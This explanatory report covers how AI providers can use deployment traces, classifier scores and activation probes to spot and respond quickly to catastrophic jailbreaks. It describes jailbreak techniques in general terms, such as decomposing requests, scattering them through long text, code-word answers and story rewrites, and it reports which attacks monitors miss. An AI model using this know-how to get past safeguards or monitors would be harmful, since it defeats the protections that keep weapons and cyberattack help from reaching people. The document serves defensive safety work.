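# Using deployment traces to detect catastrophic jailbreaks early: methods and limits

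## What deployment traces are and what makes a jailbreak catastrophic

Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offer large language models to the public and train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or attacks on computer systems. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around this training. Each use of a model leaves the provider with a record, called a deployment trace, containing the user's prompts, the model's answers, and data about the account and the time. Early warning means learning from these traces that somebody has found a new jailbreak before many people use it or anyone does serious harm with it.

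In an invented example, a man opens an account one evening, pays by card and asks a model for help with one step in making a biological weapon. The model refuses, and over the next two evenings he rewords the request forty times without success. The provider now has every prompt, every refusal or blocked answer, a suspicion score for each from the software that screens the traffic, and the time of every attempt, all under one account. Anyone who read these records in order would see what he was trying to do.

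Then the next version works. The provider stores the prompt and the full answer, but nothing marks the exchange as a success. Its score was low, which is why the answer went out, so in storage it looks like any other request the model answered that day. The man posts his prompt in a private chat group run by another company, and the provider has no record of the post. Two days later, five accounts in different countries send the same wording around five different requests, and each gets an answer on the first try. The failed attempts were the clearest sign that somebody was searching for a jailbreak, and they are all in the first account's records. The later accounts show no sign except the repeated wording, which the provider will notice only if it compares accounts.

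Persistence of this kind generally makes attacks more likely to succeed. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 commercial models by the networking company Cisco, with roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 attacks that adapted over several turns. About 18% of the single prompts and 73% of the adaptive attacks succeeded against Google's Gemini 3 Pro. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the success rate rose from a few per cent to nearly 25%. Amazon's Nova models, however, resisted the adaptive attacks better than the single prompts.

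### What a trace contains

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) formally defines the trace at turn *t* as the list of all messages up to that turn, where each message is a triple of sender, receiver and content. The senders include tools as well as people, because many models now search the web, run code and read email for users. A harmful instruction can therefore arrive in an email the model opens (a "prompt injection") while the user's own prompts are innocent.

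A provider's records add several things that lie outside the conversation.

| Part of the trace | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The request, and the wording that got it past the safeguards | Intent: a vaccine researcher and an attacker may ask the same thing |
| Outputs | Whether the model refused, and how much it gave away | Whether the answer was correct |
| Tool calls | What the model did: code run, messages sent, files opened | What followed outside the provider's systems |
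| Classifier scores | How suspicious the exchange looked at the time | Why a score is low: harmless talk and successful evasion both produce low scores |
| Account and payment data | Which conversations belong together | Who is really at the keyboard |
| Times | The order and pace of attempts, and sudden bursts across accounts | Whether a burst is an attack or a fashion |

Uncertainty about who is using an account is a practical problem. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions misuse through credentials stolen from business customers, where the account data point to a respectable firm.

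Detectors can also use data that is not normally stored. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, lists a model's activations among the possible inputs to a detector. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes and generates text. They normally disappear after the computation, though the score a detector derived from them remains. A provider that later builds a better detector of this type has to run the stored text through the model again to apply it to past traces.

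### Jailbreaks, exploits and payloads

Definitions of "jailbreak" differ on whether the attempt has to succeed. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* counts any user input intended to get round the safety constraints, while Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counts only techniques that bypass the safeguards. The man in the example produced dozens of jailbreaks by the first definition and one by the second. The second suits early warning better, because providers want to know when someone finds a technique that works. Inputs that fail can then be called attempts.

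A jailbreak prompt consists of an exploit, which defeats the safeguard, and a payload, which is the harmful request. In the example, users passed the exploit to one another, and the payload changed with each user. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Beyond AUROC*. One published set of attack prompts repeated the same underlying request with small variations in the exploit, so a detector could have scored well on it by recognising the request. The researchers therefore combined the same attack construction with 850 different requests. A detector that still fires on those prompts has picked up something about the exploit, which is what a provider needs to recognise when a new user sends it with a different request.

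A universal jailbreak is an exploit that works for many different payloads. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical weapons. FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks, built from publicly documented techniques, against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each working one cost about $58 to find for Grok and $278 for Gemini. It found none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but those models may still have universal jailbreaks that the search missed. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports that one has since gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

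### What makes a jailbreak catastrophic

A jailbreak is catastrophic if it unlocks help with mass-casualty weapons or severe cyberattacks and the attacker could not easily get that help otherwise.

The subject matter of most bypasses is not dangerous enough to make them catastrophic. A prompt that makes a chatbot swear or insult a politician embarrasses the provider but gives nobody a new means of doing harm. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks likewise excludes tricks that make a model reveal its system prompt (the standing instructions it works under), which the company publishes anyway.

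The other condition requires a comparison with existing tools. Anthropic illustrates it with Log4Shell, a grave flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw then would have been very valuable to an attacker, assuming nothing else could find it. A jailbroken model that finds it today gives an attacker nothing new, because every scanner detects it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that the Frontier Model Forum's rating framework of November 2026 also measures a jailbreak against existing tools.

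This comparison was central to a dispute in June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that made Claude Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of it and put export controls on the model and its sibling Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic classed the bypass as minor. It had an obvious interest in that verdict because its main product was off the market, but it was right to run the test. A trace could not have replaced the test, because traces record only what the model wrote and so can't show what the attacker could have obtained elsewhere.

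A jailbreak that gets past the safeguard may also make the model's answers less accurate. In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, some jailbreaking methods cut a model's score on a test of doctoral-level science from 74% to as little as 32%. A long reply to an attacker's question about a pathogen may therefore be wrong, and a reviewer needs real expertise to tell.

Universal and catastrophic are different properties of a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may provide nothing that a library doesn't. A jailbreak that unlocks only one dangerous capability may still be catastrophic if the model is very strong. Breadth does raise the danger because, as Anthropic points out, a broad jailbreak is more likely to cover every step of an attack that requires several.

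### The safeguard layers

Providers use several safeguards because each one misses some harmful requests or outputs. The innermost is safety training, which teaches the model to refuse. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* treats it as the baseline to which the company adds stronger measures for more dangerous models. Safety training happens before release and doesn't use live traffic, although old traces can supply examples for the next round. During deployment, refusals appear in the trace's output field as ordinary prose, so later software has to recognise them. Users get round safety training by rephrasing a request or by decomposition, which means splitting a harmful task into requests that each look harmless.

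The next layer is the real-time classifier, a separate model that scores prompts, outputs or internal activity for signs of misuse and can stop an answer before the user has it. Anthropic does this in two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the model's activations and takes very little compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger ensemble. The ensemble evaluates the prompt and answer together because an attacker can tell the model to use code words that make the answer alone look like a cooking recipe. The classifiers run while the trace is still forming, and their scores and blocks become part of it. A block is weak evidence of malice because Anthropic sets its cyber classifiers to stop many requests that it knows are probably benign, as a safety margin. A programmer fixing a bug can therefore trigger the same recorded block as an intruder.

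Offline monitoring analyzes traces after the answers have gone out. It can't take an answer back, but because it doesn't have to work in real time, it can use larger models, human reviewers and whole histories. The Frontier Model Forum values stored logs because they let developers find patterns that the real-time systems missed and learn what a classifier fails to detect. In the example, this is the first layer with a real chance of catching the man, since it can compare the successful exchange with the forty failures. Stateful monitoring means judging a request together with earlier requests or with requests from linked accounts. It requires the provider to keep the data for some time, which is the reason Anthropic gave for introducing a 30-day retention period. Anthropic's scaling policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, includes plans to combine offline monitoring with rapid response,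 which means updating the safeguards to block a class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

Access controls determine who may use which model. They apply before the first prompt, but they also respond to what the other layers find, as when Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* team bans accounts involved in misuse. They use account data, payment data and patterns of use, such as a login from an unexpected country, and they add permissions and bans to the record. A reviewer should take these into account when reading the rest of the record. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its weapons classifiers, so an answer that would signal a jailbreak in an ordinary account may be routine in theirs, unless someone has stolen the login.

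### Detection rate, false positive rate and precision

A detector at any layer makes two kinds of error, and three ratios describe them. The counts below come from *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), which tested a monitor that adds up a harmfulness score turn by turn and raises an alarm when the total is high enough.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreaks | 306 | 2,220 | 2,526 |
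| Clean conversations | 523 | 2,951 | 3,474 |
| Total | 829 | 5,171 | 6,000 |

The detector flagged 306 of 2,526 real jailbreaks, a detection rate of 12.1%. It also flagged 523 of 3,474 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 15.1%. Of the 829 conversations it flagged, 306 were real jailbreaks, a precision of 36.9%.

The monitor's precision was 36.9%, but 42% of all conversations in the test were jailbreaks, so a reviewer would have found more jailbreaks by picking the same number of conversations at random. The attacks were chosen to defeat this type of monitor, so the result is a bad case rather than a typical one. Precision also depends on the mix of traffic. Jailbreaks make up a far smaller share of ordinary use, so the same error rates would give a much lower precision there.

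A detector's false positive rate also depends on its threshold and the prompts it receives. Most detectors output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. Tehabsim and colleagues set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of a tidy collection of harmless instructions. The same threshold flagged 23.6% of prompts from real users of a public chatbot. Jailbreaks or ordinary use can also change over time, which is called drift, and a threshold that used to work may then no longer be suitable.

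### Blocking, detecting and warning

"Catching" a jailbreak can mean blocking a request, detecting a jailbreak that worked, or warning that one is about to spread. These tasks have different deadlines, and a tool that is good at one may be useless for another.

Blocking concerns a single exchange or action, and the monitor has to flag it before the harm is complete. Pramod and colleagues test for this by marking a "harm window" in each trace, which starts when the model first commits to anything harmful and ends when it carries out the attacker's goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. In one of their traces, the model commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would stop legitimate work on a guess, while one at message 71 would come too late to block anything.

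Message 71 is early enough for detection, which means determining whether a safeguard failed in a finished conversation. Even if the provider finds out the next morning, it still learns that a working exploit exists. But the detector has to recognise success, and many detectors recognise only attack prompts, whether or not they succeed. Tehabsim and colleagues checked by hand the labels that were supposed to mark harmful answers and found them unreliable, so they claim only that their figures measure attack prompts detected, not harmful outputs prevented. By that measure, the man's failures and his one success would all count as hits.

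A warning is about an exploit and how it may be used in the future. To give one, a provider needs to judge whether a campaign is under way, meaning related attempts by one actor or by many people using the same exploit. It also needs some lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the harm it warns of. A warning can begin with attempts that the safeguards blocked, such as a run of forty failures. The provider doesn't need to catch every use of an exploit, provided that it catches an early one and understands what it has found. Detecting a successful jailbreak gives no grounds for a warning if the trick worked once by luck and nobody can repeat it.

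Warning tools therefore tend to monitor overall traffic as well as individual conversations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a monitor that tracks the distribution of a classifier's scores and raises an alarm when it changes, without identifying which conversation is responsible. It detected the change in 17 of 20 test settings, after 32.6 steps on average. The jailbreak texts were real, but the researchers chose when they entered the stream. An exploit that spreads from a private chat group a few users at a time may not cause such an abrupt change.

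## Is there time to act between a jailbreak's discovery and its harmful use?

A warning about a jailbreak helps only if the provider can still prevent something when the warning arrives. The argument that deployment traces can supply such warnings has five premises:

1. Time passes between the discovery of a jailbreak and serious harm.
2. The search for the jailbreak, or its early use, leaves a visible trace. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the testers who fully defeated an early version of the company's weapons classifiers needed at least 33 hours each, which leaves plenty of records, although an attacker might do his searching on another company's model.
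3. The provider can tell that trace from ordinary use. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found real jailbreaks not significantly more complex than ordinary conversations, so a detector has to look for something other than complexity.
4. The provider can act in time. Anthropic reports that it can often adjust its classifiers to close a gap within one to ten days.
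5. The action stops variants of the jailbreak too. In laboratory tests by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, a classifier retrained on one example of each attack also blocked most variants that it had not seen.

The argument needs all five premises. If harm follows discovery within an hour, even a perfect detector gives no useful warning, and a delay of months doesn't help a provider that can't recognise the jailbreak in its records. Premise 1 matters most for the choice of method, because the length of the delay determines how fast the other steps have to be.

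### How people find and copy jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed record of how jailbreaks spread. It covers 1,405 jailbreak prompts that users posted during ChatGPT's first year, from December 2022 to December 2023, mostly on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites. Most of the posters were amateurs. Of 803 accounts, 79% shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept working on theirs for more than 100 days. The researchers grouped the prompts into 131 families with similar wording. Nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts, and these families averaged two users and 42 days of posting. The larger families averaged 24 users and 208 days, and the researchers suggest that their prompts spread because they worked.

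Jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family of these prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Comments on Discord suggest the delay was deliberate, since members had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. A provider that searched only the public web would have learned of that jailbreak more than three months late. If members were using it on the provider's model in the meantime, it was already in the provider's own traces, which is a good reason to search them.

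These delays are intervals between posts, so they are weak evidence of how long an attacker waits before using a prompt. Most of the prompts were also far from catastrophic. Shen and colleagues tested them on questions that ranged from malware to legal advice and political lobbying. One prompt got GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer at least 95% of the questions and stayed online for over 240 days. But the tests used March 2023 versions of those models, so the prompt may have stopped working long before it disappeared. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time.

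Discord was still a major source of jailbreaks in 2025. *PrompTrend* (2025) found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it collected first appeared there, and argues that defenders who watch only formal repositories see an attack after users have refined it. Only 2.8% of the attacks from Discord succeeded in the paper's tests. Anyone who copies prompts from a forum therefore has to try many of them, and the provider's records will include those failures too.

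Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, describe users first discovering a jailbreak and then adopting it at scale. Their evidence for the timing is indirect, because they took daily votes from a jailbreak website active in 2023 and assumed that prompts with more votes got more use. They would have preferred real traffic, but providers keep it private. Outsiders can therefore only guess how fast an exploit spreads among a model's users, although providers could measure it.

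There is better evidence on how long it takes to find a jailbreak. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also compared two models released six months apart, and breaking one model's safeguards against biological misuse took about 40 times as much expert effort as breaking the other's. According to Computer Weekly, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose over several generations of models from minutes to several hours, which an expert can still put in within a day. FAR.AI's results from July 2026 suggest that the gap between the best and worst protected models is still wide.

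Claims of a jailbreak can follow a launch within days. The export controls over the Amazon researchers' bypass came on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Another researcher also claimed to have jailbroken the model. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of his examples did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only public information. Anthropic also reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past its safeguards, though nobody outside the company can see the usage records. At the end of June, three weeks after the launch, it knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A provider that treated the first bypass of every new model as an emergency would spend much of its time on minor bypasses.

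An attacker may also need time to get from a first success to a jailbreak good enough for a weapons project. Anthropic's 2025 report describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four answered all eight, and they spent 50 hours on average. Even after seven answers, the eighth took them at least three more hours. They also had help that a real attacker lacks, since a grader told them how good their answers were. Anthropic later deployed different classifiers, which were smaller and had a lower target for false positives, and it accepts that the deployed system may be easier to beat. But the gap between 339 and four suggests that many people who get one dangerous answer are still far from getting reliable help.

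### When one answer is enough

This delay is irrelevant if a single answer is enough to cause great harm. The attacker asks once, receives the answer and closes the account. The provider may recognise the exchange an hour later and block the exploit the same day, but even accurate detection is too late to stop that attacker, who already has the answer.

Cybersecurity provides a realistic example. Under its draft severity scale, Anthropic can raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a hard-to-find, previously unknown critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or works only sometimes. Reliability matters much less to someone who can try fifty times and needs to succeed once than to someone who needs help every day for a month.

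Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response may be inadequate on its own in such cases. They expect it to work better when the attacker needs a long series of exchanges, each doing little harm by itself, because the provider can fix the problem before the attacker finishes. This reply is sound, but it limits the scope of early warning and doesn't address attacks that need only a single answer.

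If most people who discover jailbreaks are benign and use methods similar to those of attackers, the provider can learn about an exploit before anyone puts it to dangerous use. For example, a hobbyist might use a jailbreak to get a model to repeat a swear word. If monitoring detects the method and the provider blocks it, an attacker who tries the same method a week later won't get even the one answer he needs. Warning can therefore help even against harms that require only a single answer, as long as someone other than the attacker succeeds first.

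How often that happens is unknown. Peng and colleagues state it as a condition and don't estimate the share of finders who are benign. The Amazon case is one example, since researchers found the bypass and the provider learned of it. The many casual posters in the 2023 data are also examples, although posting a jailbreak on Reddit doesn't prove good intentions. The Discord users who kept their prompts private are counterexamples. Even benign finders can't always tell the provider. AI Frontiers argues that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, even though companies can usually fix one once they know of it. Traces partly solve this problem, because the provider may find the exploit in its records without a report. They don't help if a skilled attacker uses methods that hobbyists never try.

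### Which attacks leave time

Early warning is most likely to work against a novice trying to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic expects someone with a basic scientific education to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. This estimate comes from consulting outside experts, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and Anthropic does not claim to have observed such a project. The estimate is plausible because much of the work is physical, and people who run into trouble in a laboratory need advice about problems they could not have foreseen when they started.

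Anthropic is less sure about attackers who get a detailed plan in one short session and carry it out without the model. It left these cases out of its main analysis because it thinks someone with months to spend would benefit more from repeated advice. It also acknowledges that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough. For example, a trained scientist who is missing only one step may need just one answer.

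Cyberattacks vary more. Finding a vulnerability may take one answer, while a long intrusion involves getting into a network, moving through it, avoiding detection and stealing or destroying something. Each stage gives the provider another chance to notice. But the attacker doesn't have to grow or synthesise anything, and a model that writes and runs the code itself may get through several stages in an afternoon, so an attack that requires many answers won't necessarily take many days.

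Two criteria in Anthropic's draft scale are about speed. "Ease of weaponization" measures how little effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack, and "discoverability" measures how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A jailbreak that is already public and works on the first prompt scores high on both and leaves almost no time to respond. For the most severe class, Anthropic plans to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor its main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. The company would need these arrangements only if it expected to have hours rather than weeks to respond to some jailbreaks.

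### A timeline

The time available to act depends heavily on how long the attacker's project takes. In a hypothetical case, somebody finds a jailbreak on day 0 and other people begin to copy it on day 7. The provider detects it on day 8 and has a fix in place at the start of day 10. An attacker who copies the jailbreak on day 7 and needs 30 days of help gets only 3 before losing access. Without the fix he would have finished on day 37, so detection on day 8 gave a lead time of 29 days.

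| Attacker | Starts | Help he needs | Help he gets before the fix | When the warning comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the jailbreak for a long project | Day 7 | 30 days | 3 days | 29 days before he could finish |
| Found the jailbreak himself, long project | Day 0 | 30 days | 10 days | 22 days before he could finish |
| Copies the jailbreak for a single answer | Day 7 | One answer | All of it | 1 day too late |
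| Found the jailbreak himself, single answer | Day 0 | One answer | All of it | 8 days too late |

A slower fix can also arrive in time if the project is long. If the provider needs ten days, the upper end of Anthropic's usual range, the fix arrives on day 18, when the copier has had 11 days of help. In the Fable 5 case, 19 days passed between the export controls and the model's return with a new classifier. A fix that slow would arrive on day 27, after 20 of the copier's 30 days. He would still be short of his goal, though he might have enough to finish on his own. However, nobody could use the bypass on Fable 5 during those 19 days, because Anthropic had withdrawn the model. Suspending access can thus replace a quick fix, but it also cuts off every legitimate user.

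Responding faster after day 7 does not stop the copier who needs only one answer. The provider would have to fix the jailbreak before copying starts, which means detecting it by day 5 if a fix takes two days. The provider could do this if the finder is a hobbyist who uses the jailbreak openly in the first few days, or if it notices the search for the jailbreak, as it might have done with the forty failed attempts in the earlier example. If the finder is the attacker, the provider can detect him in time only by noticing the search.

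A weakness of the calculation for the long project is that it treats all 30 days of help as equally valuable and assumes that the attacker can't speed up. An attacker who expects a fix has good reason to ask all his questions at once, and three days is easily enough time for dozens of them. But he can't ask in advance about failures that haven't happened yet. Losing the other 27 days therefore hurts him a lot if troubleshooting is the hard part of the project, but very little if the hard part is getting a written plan.

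### Modelling bans and response time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a quantitative model. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated threshold. The paper's example is a hypothetical developer whose model could help a novice cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

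The developer first measures how much its safeguards slow an attacker down. Experts write a set of harmful requests that the attacker's project would involve, and paid testers try to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the time spent evading safeguards against the number of requests answered.

Bans enter the model as lost time. The developer doesn't ban the testers, because they would then spend their time opening accounts when they should be looking for jailbreaks. It tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their hours. A separate team sets the size of the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks. If that team needs 12 hours to obtain a new account, a tester who would have lost four accounts gets another 48 hours on his total. (These numbers are invented.)

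The model assumes that the attacker asks the same questions in the same order as he would without safeguards, only later. Let *p*(*t*) be his chance of success after *t* days with an unprotected model, and *q*(*t*) his chance with safeguards in place. If he makes *n* requests a day and loses *E*(*r*) days to the safeguards over his first *r* requests, then

*q*(*r*/*n* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*n*).

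Suppose an attacker has 60 requests to make and can make two a day with an unprotected model, so he would finish in 30 days. If evading the safeguards adds half a day per request, he needs 60 days instead. His chance of success by day 60 is then the same as it would have been by day 30 without the safeguards.

Some attackers will have given up by then. Clymer and colleagues represent this with a distribution *f*(*t*) of the time that attackers are willing to spend, which experts have to estimate. The yearly risk is then

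*a* × *D* × ∫ *q*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the expected number of attempts in a year and *D* the expected damage from a successful one. Subtracting the risk that would exist without the model gives the model's own contribution. A ban reduces this figure even if the attacker always manages to open another account, because each new account uses up time and patience.

To study response time, the researchers simulate many attackers who start on different dates, then let a universal jailbreak defeat the safeguards for all of them at once. From then on, each attacker progresses as fast as he would with an unprotected model, starting from whatever chance of success he has already reached. The risk rises gradually because most of the projects are still far from finished. In their example, it crosses the threshold after three months. The developer has promised to fix the safeguards or restrict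 access within one month of seeing that the risk is heading for the threshold, which leaves about two months to notice the jailbreak.

Clymer and colleagues call the one-month limit arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings in what they describe as a toy model, so neither figure is a measurement. The method is more useful than the result because a developer can enter its own estimates and check whether its response is fast enough. But the method can't establish that time passes between discovery and harm, because it assumes this by counting only attempts that take more than two weeks.

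Two other assumptions in the simulation probably make the three months too generous. The first is that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would never have looked for their own. The second is that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from asking more, which rules out an attacker who collects all his answers before the fix. Separately, the threshold applies to expected harm across all attackers, so one who was nearly finished when the safeguards fell could succeed well within the month.

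Clymer and colleagues say that a developer probably couldn't update its safeguards quickly enough to stop an attack that takes only a few days, and they leave this problem to future work. Against such an attack, a provider has to block the first dangerous answer or recognise the search that leads up to it.

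## Signals in a conversation and the recognition of unseen jailbreaks

Providers have to work from what single conversations show, whether they hope to block the first dangerous answer or notice the search for it. They can detect a jailbreak from classifier scores, a run of refusals that ends in an answer, near-misses, and the model's internal activity. These signals are most reliable for attacks that resemble earlier ones, so providers also need a way to recognise exploits unlike any in their records.

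### Scores on prompts and answers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic built from two classifiers. One scored the prompt, and the other scored the answer as the model wrote it, so it could cut off an answer halfway. Anthropic trained both on synthetic examples generated from a written "constitution" that defines harmful and permissible content. If a new danger appears, the company can amend the constitution and generate new examples.

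Each classifier checked only half of the exchange, and attackers exploited this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scatter a harmful request through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble it, so the prompt classifier receives only fragments. Other attacks disguise the answer, for example with the code words mentioned earlier. The researchers, all at Anthropic, therefore built an exchange classifier, which scores the prompt, then keeps scoring the prompt and answer together as the answer grows. This used 50% more compute than the old pair. To reduce compute, they added a lighter classifier that passes only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier, and later replaced the lighter one with a probe.

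Testers competing for bounties tried to make each version answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (old pair = 100) | Production traffic refused |
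|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.87 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.89 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.88 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.51 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The savings are clear, but the ranking of the newer designs by robustness is uncertain because testers found so few vulnerabilities. One more success against the probe design would have raised its rate to about 1.0 per 100,000 attempts, slightly above the exchange classifier's. The bounties and questions also changed between tests. No bounty hunter found a jailbreak that got all eight answers at that level of detail from either two-stage design, but experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with a lightweight classifier in front, using automated tools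 and a lot of effort.

The probe design's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment in December 2025, in which the system scored live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the result. It would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the system in the 2025 paper. At that rate, it would rarely get in the way of ordinary users. But the rate doesn't measure how many jailbreaks the system catches in live use, because Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of the flagged queries were real attacks, and any jailbreaks it missed would be among the queries it didn't flag.

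### Refusals, sudden answers and near-misses

A provider can interpret a low score better when it knows what came before it. In the invented example of the man with forty failed attempts, the successful exchange looked harmless by itself, but it was suspicious as the forty-first version of a request that the model had kept refusing. To find such cases, a provider can label every reply as a refusal, a block or an answer, and compare successive requests by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that lie close together for texts with similar meanings. It can then raise an alarm when a request gets an answer after many similar ones were refused or blocked.

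The bounty tests suggest that these runs of failures can be long. The testers made 198,000 attempts on the probe design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. An attacker who has to search on the live model would probably leave many failures too. But the signal is absent when an attacker searches elsewhere, or copies a working exploit and succeeds on the first try.

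Innocent users also reword requests that fail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that Anthropic's classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for help with a résumé, possibly because résumés contain so much personal information. They also wrongly flagged programming questions related to security. A job seeker will naturally reword a blocked request until it works. A count of refusals is therefore a poor signal unless the provider also considers what the user was asking for. The provider should look into a user who rewords a question about a pathogen forty times, but if the request is for a cover letter, the classifier probably needs fixing.

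Near-misses are exchanges that almost triggered a safeguard or almost defeated one. A provider can find the first kind by keeping every exchange that scores just below the threshold. Anthropic's two-stage design already produces a similar list. In the shadow deployment, the probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system refused 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, about 54,500 would therefore be flagged by the probe but not refused. Nearly all of them are presumably harmless, and no team could read them all, but offline monitoring can examine them far more thoroughly than it could examine the full million.

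To find attempts that almost defeated a safeguard, a provider has to grade the answers. In the bounty tests, a language model wrote a checklist for each question, and other language models counted how many of its points an answer covered. Suppose one user's answers cover 10% of a checklist on Monday, 25% on Tuesday and 40% on Wednesday. All three fail if the pass mark is 50%, but the rise shows that the user is getting close. The method works only for questions that the provider thought of in advance, and it cannot warn of an exploit that goes from complete failure to complete success in one step.

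### The model's internal activity

A probe looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations. For each token (a word or part of a word), it multiplies the activations *x*(*t*) by a set of learned weights *w* and adds a constant:

*z*(*t*) = *w* · *x*(*t*) + *b*.

A high *z* indicates harm. Cunningham and colleagues averaged *z* over 16 consecutive tokens during training so that a single odd word would not trigger an alarm.

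The researchers also had to train the probe on labels that applied to whole exchanges, although many harmful exchanges begin harmlessly. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent paragraph and only one turns into a request for a weapon. Standard training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the opening, because half of the examples with that opening are labelled harmful. The researchers therefore gave most of the training weight to the tokens at which the probe was most confident of harm, so it could rate the opening as harmless without a penalty.

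Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. They tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with roughly 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work they had kept out of the training data. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary chat, about 1.4% of the attacks got through. That was almost as good as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a drawback for a safeguard against biological weapons.

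*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) shows how much a probe's success depends on the type of prompt. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, used short prompts and synthetic conversations to train probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They tested the probes on different data, including prompts of up to a million tokens with a harmful request buried in harmless code, and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

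| Detector | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Probe that takes the highest tokens | 9.5% | 0.0% | 20.9% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Probe that takes the highest ten-token stretch | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
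| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

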